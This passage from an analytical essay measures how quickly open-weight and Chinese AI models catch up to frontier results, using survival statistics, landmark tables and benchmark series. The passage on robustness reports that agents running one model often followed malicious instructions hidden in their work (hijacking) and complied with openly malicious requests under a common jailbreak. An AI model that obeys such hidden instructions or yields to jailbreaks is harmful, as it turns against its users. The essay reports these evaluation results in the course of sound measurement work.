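After the three matches at four months, six results remain. Two belong to the youngest group and leave the count at six months, because their later outcomes aren't known yet. That leaves four at ten months, when two are matched. Of the last two, one leaves the count at 12 months and the other is matched at 20.

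The average interval is the area under the curve of S(t). All the results remain unmatched for the first four months, two thirds for the next six and one third for the last ten, so the average is 4 + 6 × 2/3 + 10 × 1/3 = 11.3 months. This is the true average, whereas averaging only the completed intervals gave 8.7 months.

The method removes the bias but can't make up for a lack of data. It estimates that one third of results are still unmatched after ten months, with a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The curve's final drop to zero depends on a single result. Without the oldest group, the curve would stop at one third and we couldn't calculate the average. The median would still be ten months, because that is when the share of unmatched results first drops below half. For recent AI models, where the longest intervals haven't ended, the median is the safer figure to report.

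A single curve also assumes that new results take as long to match as old ones did, which is the point in dispute. A simple test for a trend is to compare groups of results at the same age. In the example, followers matched one result in three within six months in every group, so there is no sign of a change. If followers were getting faster, they would have matched a larger share of the newer results in that time. The test needs a full list of the leader's results, including those nobody has matched.

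### When only the matches are on the list

Often no such list exists. Someone who searches for replications will find the successful ones and may never learn which other results could have been replicated. Those missing results are truncated, meaning they are absent from the data, whereas a censored result is on the list with its interval unfinished. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* treats truncation and censoring as separate biases because they need different corrections.

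Seaman and colleagues describe a version of the Kaplan–Meier method for truncated data that works backwards from the longest interval. For each interval length, it takes the matches that took that long or less and calculates what share took exactly that long. It uses only results old enough for a match of that length to have appeared.

In the example, only the oldest group could include a 20-month interval, and one of its three intervals is that long. So a third of all intervals are estimated to last 20 months. The two older groups contain four intervals of ten months or less, and two of those lasted ten months. So half of the remaining two thirds, or another third of all intervals, are estimated to last ten months, and the final third four months. The average is again 11.3 months, even though the calculation uses no unmatched results.

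This works only because some of the results are old enough for every interval to have ended. Seaman and colleagues stress that truncated data can't be used to estimate how many cases take longer than the longest period observed. A list of replications looks the same whether followers eventually match everything or never match a fifth of the leader's results. To tell these cases apart, someone has to list the leader's results first and then look for matches.

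### Eight landmark results

The table starts from well-known results and lists the follower that came closest to each one. It mixes several kinds of follower, so it doesn't measure the open-weight lag or the Chinese lag.

| Leader's result | Closest follower | Status | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol at Go, March 2016 | Fine Art (Tencent), by March 2017 | Matched | 12 months |
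| OpenAI Five beats the Dota 2 world champions, April 2019 | None known | Unmatched, apparently not attempted | More than 91 months |
| AlphaStar reaches the top league in StarCraft II, October 2019 | TStarBot-X (Tencent), November 2020 | Partly matched | 13 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | OPT-175B (Meta, open-weight), May 2022 | Matched | 23 months |
| AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes, November 2020 | RoseTTAFold (academic team), mid-2021 | Partly matched | About 7 months |
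| DALL·E 2 generates images from text, April 2022 | Stable Diffusion (open-weight), August 2022 | Matched, in users' judgement | 4.5 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | R1 (Chinese, open-weight), January 2025 | Matched | 4.3 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Chinese, open-weight), August 2026 | Partly matched | 4.2 months |

What counts as a match is debatable in nearly every row. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. According to Quartz's *Google's Alpha Go now has a serious game playing rival*, Tencent began work on Fine Art the same month. In November, Fine Art won one game and lost one against Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, and after an update in February 2017 it beat him ten times in a row. But Fine Art never played AlphaGo, which had also improved. Around the New Year, a newer version of AlphaGo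 called Master won 60 straight games against professionals.

Fine Art's most impressive result came in January 2018, about a year after Master's winning streak, when it gave Ke Jie a two-stone handicap and still won (International Go Federation, *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P*). Facebook's researchers set out to reproduce AlphaGo Zero, a later version that learned without human games. About six and a half months after DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, Tian and Zitnick (2018) announced in *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo* that their program had won all 14 games against four of the world's top 30 players. ELF OpenGo and AlphaGo Zero were both so much better than any human that beating humans can't show whether they were equally good.

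AlphaFold 2's interval is unfinished because DeepMind revealed how the model worked before anyone had matched it. According to Epoch AI, DeepMind published the model's exact design and training methods on the same day as the paper on RoseTTAFold, which had come close to matching it. DeepMind also released the code. After that, nobody could show how long a full match would have taken without DeepMind's help.

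The four full matches took 12, 23, 4.5 and 4.3 months, an average of 11. The Kaplan–Meier average rises to 13 months when it also includes AlphaFold 2, which was unmatched when DeepMind published its code after 7.5 months, and Mythos Preview, which was not fully matched after eight. Counting the three partial matches as matches instead lowers the average by about three months, to just under ten. There are too few results to conclude more than that.

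On the looser standard, the intervals do get shorter after GPT-3, and truncation can't be the reason, since followers have had years to match everything before 2026. But game-playing programs, language models and image generators are very different projects. People also chose these landmarks in hindsight, and a result is more likely to be remembered as a landmark if others rushed to copy it.

### Too hard, or not attempted?

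OpenAI Five has gone unmatched for longer than anything else in the table. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it beat OG, the reigning world champions of the team video game Dota 2, by two games to none in April 2019. Tencent, the most likely follower, chose to work on its own mobile game, Honor of Kings, so the gap of more than seven years doesn't mean that rivals needed that long to catch up.

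Tencent's Honor of Kings system won 40 of 42 matches against professionals in 2020. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025), Honor of Kings is simpler than Dota 2, with a smaller map, fewer skills per character and usually shorter matches. However, Tencent's system handled 40 characters, while OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of Dota 2's characters and banned some items, according to *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Tencent could probably have built a strong Dota 2 program, but had little reason to.

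If nobody tried to match a result, the time that has passed is almost no evidence of how long a follower would need. Such a result should be left out of the average, or counted only up to the date when followers lost interest. Someone measuring how long the leader was alone with an ability, for whatever reason, would still include it.

AlphaStar is harder to classify. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) first built a faithful copy of DeepMind's training method at a much smaller scale. Their system generated training games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30 of its speed. The copy failed, and within days its main player had settled on one of two early attacks and stopped exploring other strategies.

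The Tencent researchers then added methods of their own, such as training opponents that specialised in particular strategies and writing some of the game's basic logic into the training. After 57 days, the new program beat two players from the second-highest league 11–0 and 13–0, and two from the highest league 7–0 and 4–1. But it played only one of the game's three races, on one map. Unlike AlphaStar's final version, it also didn't have to move a camera to observe the map.

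Matching AlphaStar was too hard at Tencent's scale, and apparently nobody tried again at DeepMind's. Followers often weigh the expected cost against the benefit, and may not try if they expect to fail. Those that try and fail may not publish, so it isn't always possible to tell whether a result was too hard to match or was never attempted.

Followers had little commercial reason to match the StarCraft and Dota 2 results, but whether to include them greatly affects the estimate. If both count as still unmatched, the median for the eight landmarks is 23 months, and the average can't be calculated because the Kaplan–Meier curve never reaches zero. Without those two games, the median is 12 months.

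Completed intervals can also include time when nobody was attempting a match. Meta's OPT-175B, an open-weight model built to replicate GPT-3, came out 23 months after GPT-3. By one estimate, Meta's project lasted only 78 days, with a total computing cost of about $6 million, compared with $49 million for GPT-3. Most of the 23 months must have passed before the project started. Some of that time went into learning from other research, but some passed because nobody had decided to build and share such a model.

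If companies now start copying a new result sooner, intervals will shrink even if the work takes as long as before. The intervals would really be shorter, but they would stop shrinking once followers started immediately. Epoch AI gives three months as an example of how long a new training run might take a follower that already knew exactly what to do. A much faster match usually means the follower was already working on something similar or could add the ability to an existing model.

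### How close is Mythos Preview to a full match?

Whether a recent result counts as matched can depend on who tests it and when, as with Mythos Preview. On April 30, 23 days after that model's launch, Willison (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another closed US model, comparable to Mythos Preview at finding security flaws. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* adds that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks on a company network.

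Later results made the match look less complete. AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed that simulation in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for GPT-5.5. Luck could easily explain that difference. But the newer version also completed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no model had completed it before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test how well a model writes working exploits. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. GPT-5.5 was therefore four or five months of progress behind Mythos Preview, at the trend's pace. A list that counted GPT-5.5 as a match would record a catch-up interval of less than a month.

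The nearest open-weight match, GLM-5.3, was close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits but not at multi-stage attacks. Counting Mythos Preview as matched adds a 4.2-month interval to the list, while counting it as unmatched adds a result that has gone eight months so far without a match. Because Mythos Preview is the newest and most closely watched result, the analyst's standard for a match can determine whether catch-up intervals appear to be getting shorter or longer.

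### Starting from the first model of an era

A list's starting points can also favour short intervals. Cloutier and colleagues start each era with its first closed model. The leaders often surpass that model quickly, so it may be well below the frontier by the time a follower catches up to it.

The effect of moving to a later starting model depends on how quickly each side climbs from the first level to the second:

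interval from the later model = interval from the first model + followers' time between the two levels − leaders' time between them

For the second and third eras, the leaders made the climb faster than the followers did, so the later model gives a longer interval. In the first era it was the other way round:

| First model and later model | Leaders' time between them | Open-weight followers' time | Interval from the first model | Interval from the later model |
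|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 14.4 months | 5.1 months | 16.8 months | 7.5 months |
| o1-preview and the full o1 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 7.2 |
| Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

The first and third rows use SemiAnalysis's scores, and the second uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. The open-weight model DeepSeek V3 caught GPT-4o in December 2024. Cloutier and colleagues treat the two as matched, although V3 scored 94.1 and GPT-4o scored 95.5.

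Using the later models lengthens the two recent intervals by one to three months and shortens the oldest by more than nine months. The intervals become 7.5, 7.2 and 6.1 months, so the steep decline almost disappears. The first era changes so much because OpenAI's releases after GPT-4 barely raised the frontier that followers had to match. According to Cloutier and colleagues, the company designed GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to be cheaper and faster rather than smarter.

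The flatter series is no better a measure, because it skips GPT-4, which open-weight models took more than 16 months to surpass. A fair list would include every new level the leaders reached in each era, easy or hard. With only one starting model per era, the choice of model can make the catch-up time appear to halve repeatedly, hardly fall at all, or do anything in between.

### Models that never reach the list

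So far, every interval has started on the day the leader announced or released something. But leaders have their models before then, and some models are never released. If a leader keeps a strong model to itself, neither the achievement nor the time followers take to match it appears in the list. The missing results may well be the ones on which the leader is furthest ahead, since companies have the most reason to restrict those models.

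The delay between the end of training and release varies a lot. It was 218 days (7.2 months) for GPT-4. For Mythos, it was an estimated 114 days (3.7 months), assuming that training ended in mid-February and counting to the release of Fable 5. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the company had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months earlier. He didn't make clear which of the model's two versions he meant. The delay was two to five months if he meant the first and six to nine if he meant the second.

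The interval for Mythos depends on the starting date. If GLM-5.3's performance counts as a match, the interval is 5.9 months from the assumed end of training, 4.2 from the limited launch of Mythos Preview and 2.2 from the release of Fable 5. A rule that accepts only generally available models would exclude Mythos Preview. OpenAI would then be the leader at this level, because GPT-5.5, as Willison noted, was available to everyone in April.

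Followers have delays too, and these work in the opposite direction:

interval between ends of training = interval between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If the leader and the follower wait equally long to publish, the interval doesn't change. The limited evidence suggests that followers' delays range from weeks to a year. Amodei said DeepSeek V3 was trained in November and December 2024, and DeepSeek released it before the end of December. DeepMind trained Gopher, a language model stronger than GPT-3, by the end of 2020 but didn't describe it publicly until December 2021. Gopher was therefore published 18 months after GPT-3, although it existed after about seven.

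Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's reasoning method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic's first public reasoning model came out more than five months after o1-preview. If the rumour is true, the release dates overstate how long Anthropic took to copy the idea, though making a finished product took longer. Some followers' models are never released. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Llama 4 Behemoth, a large model it had planned to release with open weights. Leaving out unreleased models can make an interval look too long if the missing model is a follower's, or too short if it is the leader's.

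The trend changes only if the difference between the two delays has changed. If only the leaders' delay fell, from 7.2 months to 3.7, then the interval shrank by 3.5 months more than release dates show, but by a smaller proportion. Adding 7.2 months to GPT-4's interval of 16.3 months gives 23.5. Adding 3.7 months to the 4.8 months for Opus 4.5 would give 8.5, if that model waited as long as Mythos. The interval would then have fallen by a factor of 2.8, compared with 3.4 between release dates. Neither version is firm, because only two delays have been measured or estimated, and GPT-4's may be an exception.

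A shorter delay can also hide as much progress as a longer one if the frontier is moving faster. At the pace of about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024, GPT-4's 218-day delay hid 4.8 points of progress. At the more recent pace of 14 points a year, a 114-day delay, about half as long, hides 4.4 points. If AI speeds up research inside the leading companies, their private lead could grow even while they release models as promptly as before.

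## Do the intervals still shrink on measures less open to these biases?

A bias can make every catch-up interval look too short, but it creates a false decline over time only if it grows. If preparing for benchmarks always takes three months off the measured interval, a true interval of ten months looks like seven in both 2023 and 2026.

A constant bias can still exaggerate a real decline. If true intervals fall from 18 months to nine but each looks three months too short, the measured intervals fall from 15 months to six, and a 50% drop looks like a 60% drop. This matters for the halving that Cloutier and colleagues found, because their claim is about the ratio between one generation's interval and the next.

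The biases would have to have grown a lot to explain the largest fall. On Epoch AI's index, open-weight models took 16.3 months to surpass GPT-4 and 4.3 months to surpass o1-preview. If GPT-4's followers had no help, while R1, the model that surpassed o1-preview, gained three months from preparing for tests, three from weaknesses that short tasks don't reveal and three from distillation, R1's corrected interval would be 13.3 months, still shorter than GPT-4's. Allowing six months for preparation, the top of the plausible range, would make the two equal. But followers were already preparing for tests by the time Llama-3.1-405B passed GPT-4, so GPT-4's interval would need correcting too. Scale AI found inflated mathematics scores in several model families that same year.

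### Which of the biases grew?

Benchmark preparation doesn't seem to have shortened the intervals by more months each year since January 2025, because the public and private intervals in Ihle's *How far behind are open models?* moved together. There is too little data to tell for 2023 and 2024.

Distillation from US models did grow, since US agencies date the Chinese campaigns from late 2024. scaling01 tried to estimate when it began to matter by looking for the point at which Chinese progress sped up. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese companies began improving faster than US ones between August and October 2025. scaling01 doesn't consider this a good estimate. The index covers visible skills that are easy to train for, and the analysis follows the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which may have made lucky bets. Growth in distillation affects only estimates of followers' own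 progress, not estimates of how soon abilities spread.

The evidence on general robustness is mixed. METR's 2025 data showed no clear extra lag on long tasks, while AISI found about two extra months in 2026. But followers became much harder to manipulate over the same period. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than US frontier agents to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work, an attack known as hijacking. With a common jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards), the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models. By July 2026, publicly known hijacking attacks never worked on GLM-5.2, and CAISI found that it refused most malicious cybersecurity requests even with a jailbreak. These results come from different companies' models facing different attacks,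 and GLM-5.2 never refused to build exploits when the request wasn't openly malicious, but the results don't suggest that followers' robustness is falling further behind.

Leaving out unmatched results can't explain a decline in series that look back from the follower's model.

### A faster frontier

If the frontier speeds up, intervals can shrink even while the gap in points widens. A gap of 8 ECI points equals 6.4 months when the frontier gains 1.25 points a month, but a gap of 10 points equals only 4 months when it gains 2.5. The interval really is shorter, although the follower has fallen further behind in ability.

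The frontier sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI finds that the best models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year, while the frontier has gained 14 points a year since September 2024. That speedup would more than halve the interval even if followers stayed as far behind in points.

Epoch's index shows little sign that frontier progress has sped up further. The frontier rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By mid-August 2026, no model had beaten Fable 5, whose score was by then two points below Epoch's trend line. Anthropic's own index does show a later acceleration, but a faster frontier can't explain any shrinking of catch-up intervals on Epoch's index after early 2025.

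Epoch's September 2026 scores can also be used to compare open-weight with closed models on fixed dates, which avoids choosing convenient releases. The last column gives the time since a closed model first scored at least as high as the best open-weight model.

| Date | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Gap in points | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2024 | GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x7B | 8.2 | 9.6 |
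| July 1, 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-72B | 4.7 | 15.6 |
| January 1, 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek V3 | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| July 1, 2025 | o3-pro | Revised R1 | 5.5 | 6.4 |
| January 1, 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
| July 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | GLM-5.2 | 10.5 | 7.4 |
| September 1, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 5.9 |

The gap in points goes up and down without a clear direction. The trend in the lag in months depends on the start date. The lag fell by half between July 2024 and July 2026, but it doubled between January 2025 and July 2026. Even the day chosen in July 2024 matters, because the release of Llama-3.1-405B on July 23 cut the lag from more than 16 months to about one.

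The extreme lag of July 2024 also shows that models can be far behind in time but close in score. Open-weight models were only 4.7 points behind, roughly half the gap of January 2025, but the lag was long because the frontier had barely moved for a year after GPT-4.

### One evaluator, four Chinese models

Repeated tests by one evaluator remove some of the differences between series. CAISI has assessed the strongest Chinese models since September 2025, when it compared three DeepSeek models with four US ones on 19 benchmarks. That assessment and the next, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, gave scores but no interval in months. Four public tests appear in all of CAISI's general assessments, though, so the gaps can be compared. The table shows how many percentage points each Chinese model was behind the best generally available US model that CAISI had tested:

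| Test | DeepSeek V3.1 (September 2025) | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 11.9 | 10.5 | 7.4 | 11.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 7.6 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 7.6 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 5.6 | 1.3 ahead | 3.0 | 0.9 |

The gaps on the two mathematics tests nearly disappear, but mostly because the top scores can barely rise any further. The best US model scores 100% on one test and almost 99% on the other, so any competent follower will have a similar score.

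Scores on the software test still had room to rise, and the gap there was 12 points in both September 2025 and June 2026. But a 12-point gap is a larger difference in odds near the top of the scale. The best US model's odds of solving a task were 1.65 times DeepSeek V3.1's in 2025 and 2.2 times GLM-5.2's in 2026. Part of that increase may come from how CAISI ran the tests, since its software scores depend on the tools and token limits it gives the models.

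The November figures flatter Kimi K2 Thinking, because CAISI compared it with the same US models as before, and GPT-5 was by then three months old. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. On software and cybersecurity tasks it was also behind Claude Opus 4, which had come out 5.5 months earlier. Here are some of the scores:

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
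| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 50.5% | 66.7% | 65.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 73.5% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 56.2% | 66.7% | 63.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 83.8% | 78.8% | 86.9% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3% | 66.7% | 91.9% |

Kimi K2 Thinking was therefore more than 5.5 months behind on agent work, but had already passed Opus 4 in science and mathematics. By June 2026, the cybersecurity lag had fallen to 4.3 months, based on CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6. This looks like real progress by followers, although CAISI had replaced its main cybersecurity tests in the meantime.

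CAISI's two overall estimates in months are much less useful for showing a trend, because the tests changed between them and the two models came out only 53 days apart. The later joint assessment of Kimi K3 covered only cybersecurity, so it doesn't add a third overall estimate.

### Two more readings in cybersecurity

AISI's estimate of the catch-up interval for open-weight models fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. This is the best evidence that intervals have kept shrinking, because developers did not have AISI's tests. But the drop comes mainly from short tasks.

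Epoch AI's October estimate is no lower, at six to seven months for GLM-5.3. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gets this figure by applying the method of Epoch's general index to cybersecurity benchmarks alone.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the lag grew again after AISI's study. If Epoch counted back from October, two months after GLM-5.3's launch, the lag at launch was only four to five months, well within AISI's range. If it counted back from the launch, GLM-5.3 would have been no better than the best closed models of January or February. That is hard to reconcile with AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 had already roughly matched Opus 4.6, a February model, on short tasks. Epoch has published no earlier value of this index for open-weight models, so the index shows the size of the lag but not whether it is shrinking.

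### Putting the series side by side

The newest general estimate compares open-weight with closed models up to December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a version of the Artificial Analysis index that keeps the same tests throughout, so old and new scores are comparable. Like yaroslavvb, Raschka compared each open-weight model with the first closed one that had at least the same score, but counted back from the day the weights became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama-3.1-405B, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

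By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days, only because 29 days had passed since its weights came out. EconoTimes reported the same figure the next day, but it is too long to compare with intervals measured at release.

The table puts the main series together:

| Series | Comparison | Tests | Earlier lag in months | Later lag in months | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues | Open-weight and closed | Mostly public, with a new set for each era | 16.8 (2023–24) | 4.8 (2025–26) | Down |
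| Epoch AI, general index | Open-weight and closed | Mostly public, some private | About 3 (average from 2023 to October 2025) | 4 (January–May 2026) | Slightly up |
| Dborin, average of separate tests | Open-weight and closed | 18 from Artificial Analysis | Just under 5 | Just under 5 (June 2026) | Flat |
| Raschka | Open-weight and closed | Fixed index from Artificial Analysis | 4.3 (January 2025) | 2.1 (November 2026) | Down |
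| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed | Nine public | Lowest point in January 2025 | 4–6 (May 2026) | Up |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed | Eight private | Lowest point in January 2025 | 8–10 (May 2026) | Up |
| AISI, cybersecurity | Open-weight and closed | AISI's own | 6–10 (2025) | 4–7 (mid-2026) | Down |
| Barry, cybersecurity | Open-weight and closed | Combined benchmarks | None | 6–7 (October 2026) | Unknown |
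| CAISI, overall | Chinese and US | Public and held-out | About 8 (April 2026) | About 6 (June 2026) | Down, but the tests changed |
| CAISI, cybersecurity | Chinese and US | Mostly public | More than 5.5 (November 2025) | 4.3 (June 2026) | Down, but the tests changed |

Much of the disagreement between measures comes from which skills they test. Followers have gained most in coding and cybersecurity, while Dborin found that their lag grew on most other tests. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the main Artificial Analysis index, so it gives heavy weight to the skills followers have improved most. The private tests in *How far behind are open models?* include visual puzzles, very hard mathematics and unusual machine-learning tasks, where open-weight models are weaker.

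The results also depend on which model was newest at the time of the study. Epoch's four-month average stops in May 2026, before GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. AISI tested GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release. The 17-benchmark study also dates from May, when few of its benchmarks had results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Ihle had expected V4 Pro to shorten the gap more than it had so far, and thought further scores could still change the result.

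Raschka's series and the 17-benchmark study differ on how the lag has changed since R1, though both put R1 about 4.3 months behind o1-preview. In the 17-benchmark study, the lag is lowest in January 2025 and then grows. In Raschka's series, it shrinks after R1, since both Kimi models have shorter lags. But if Raschka's series starts six months earlier, with Llama-3.1-405B, the lag falls only from 2.3 months to 2.1.

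Raschka's recent figures also depend heavily on one company, Moonshot. Without its releases, the open-weight lag on this index would look considerably longer. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on December 1.

The trend in Arena's ratings also depends on the starting date. Tunguz (2026), an investor, describes a very wide lead for closed models in 2023, nearly a year of close competition after R1, and a new jump by closed models with GPT-5.2 and Fable 5. The lead shrinks steeply when the trend is measured from 2023 but grows when it is measured from early 2025.

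China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap between the best Chinese and US models had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. That can't be the lowest on Arena's ratings, because Stanford HAI had reported a 2.7% gap there in March, and the five-point gap of February 2025 was under 0.4%. The state-run newspaper may have used another measure.

### Where forecasters expect the gap to go

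Dborin extended the trend line to zero, but the prediction was off by about three months. On the predicted day, December 3, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368 on Raschka's version of the index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337.

scaling01's forecasts for Chinese and US models show how much depends on the index. On the main Artificial Analysis index, the trend lines cross in late 2027. On Epoch's index they never do. By scaling01's estimates, Moonshot gains 13.8 ECI points a year and OpenAI 14.3, so the gap between them would widen by half a point a year. Z.ai gains 16.2 and would need about four years to close an 8-point gap with OpenAI. Against Anthropic, which gains 18.1 a year even without Mythos Preview, both Chinese companies would fall further behind.

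scaling01 also estimated when each company would reach Mythos Preview's level, which it put at 161 points. The central dates were December 23, 2026 for Moonshot and December 31 for Z.ai. Moonshot may have got there early. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Fable 5, which has 162.5 points on Epoch's. If Epoch's index ranks the two models the same way, Moonshot passed the target by November 4, seven weeks ahead of the forecast. That is a big "if", because the two families of index differed by about three months on Kimi K3.

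Another of scaling01's arguments has held up less well. In July, scaling01 suggested that Kimi K3 seemed close only because US companies were holding back much larger models, and that nobody would talk of catching up once Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 were out. Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on Raschka's index 64 days later. But Kimi K3.1 Pro completes fewer than half as many of Surge AI's finance jobs as GPT-6 Astra does, so the argument may still hold for long and difficult work.

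Figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) suggest that open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. Using METR's data, it estimates that open-weight models are 4.4 months behind on the length of tasks they can complete. That length doubles every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. The lag is therefore 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 doublings, and open-weight models close it by 1/3.9 − 1/5.5 = 0.075 doublings a month. At that rate, they would catch up in about 11 months.

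This result is very sensitive to the leaders' speed. scaling01 puts the doubling time for AI models at about four months. If that is right for the closed frontier, followers gain only 0.006 doublings a month and would need about ten years to close the same distance. METR has published no result for a Chinese model newer than Kimi K2 Thinking, so the estimate for open-weight models can't reflect the followers of 2026. Mozilla, which supports open-source AI, counted a gap of five ECI points on September 1, well below Epoch's spring average of eight. But one such reading is a poor basis for a forecast, because the table of fixed dates puts the gap at 10.5 just two months earlier, before Kimi K3.

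The main argument for a widening gap is that leading companies can afford more experiments and larger training runs, so their advantage should grow if computing power matters as much as it used to. But Lambert, in a post that the site 4o4-ai summarises, was surprised that this advantage had not produced a growing lead, especially since mid-2025. He expects open-weight developers to keep pace on established benchmarks, but closed models to remain more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores.

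In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed companies could pull ahead by training their models directly on feedback from users. Developers whose models run on other people's computers see much less of that feedback. He thinks the long-term gap depends more on economics than on technical ability. If followers can't earn enough to pay for the next round of training, their catch-up intervals will lengthen even if ideas spread quickly.
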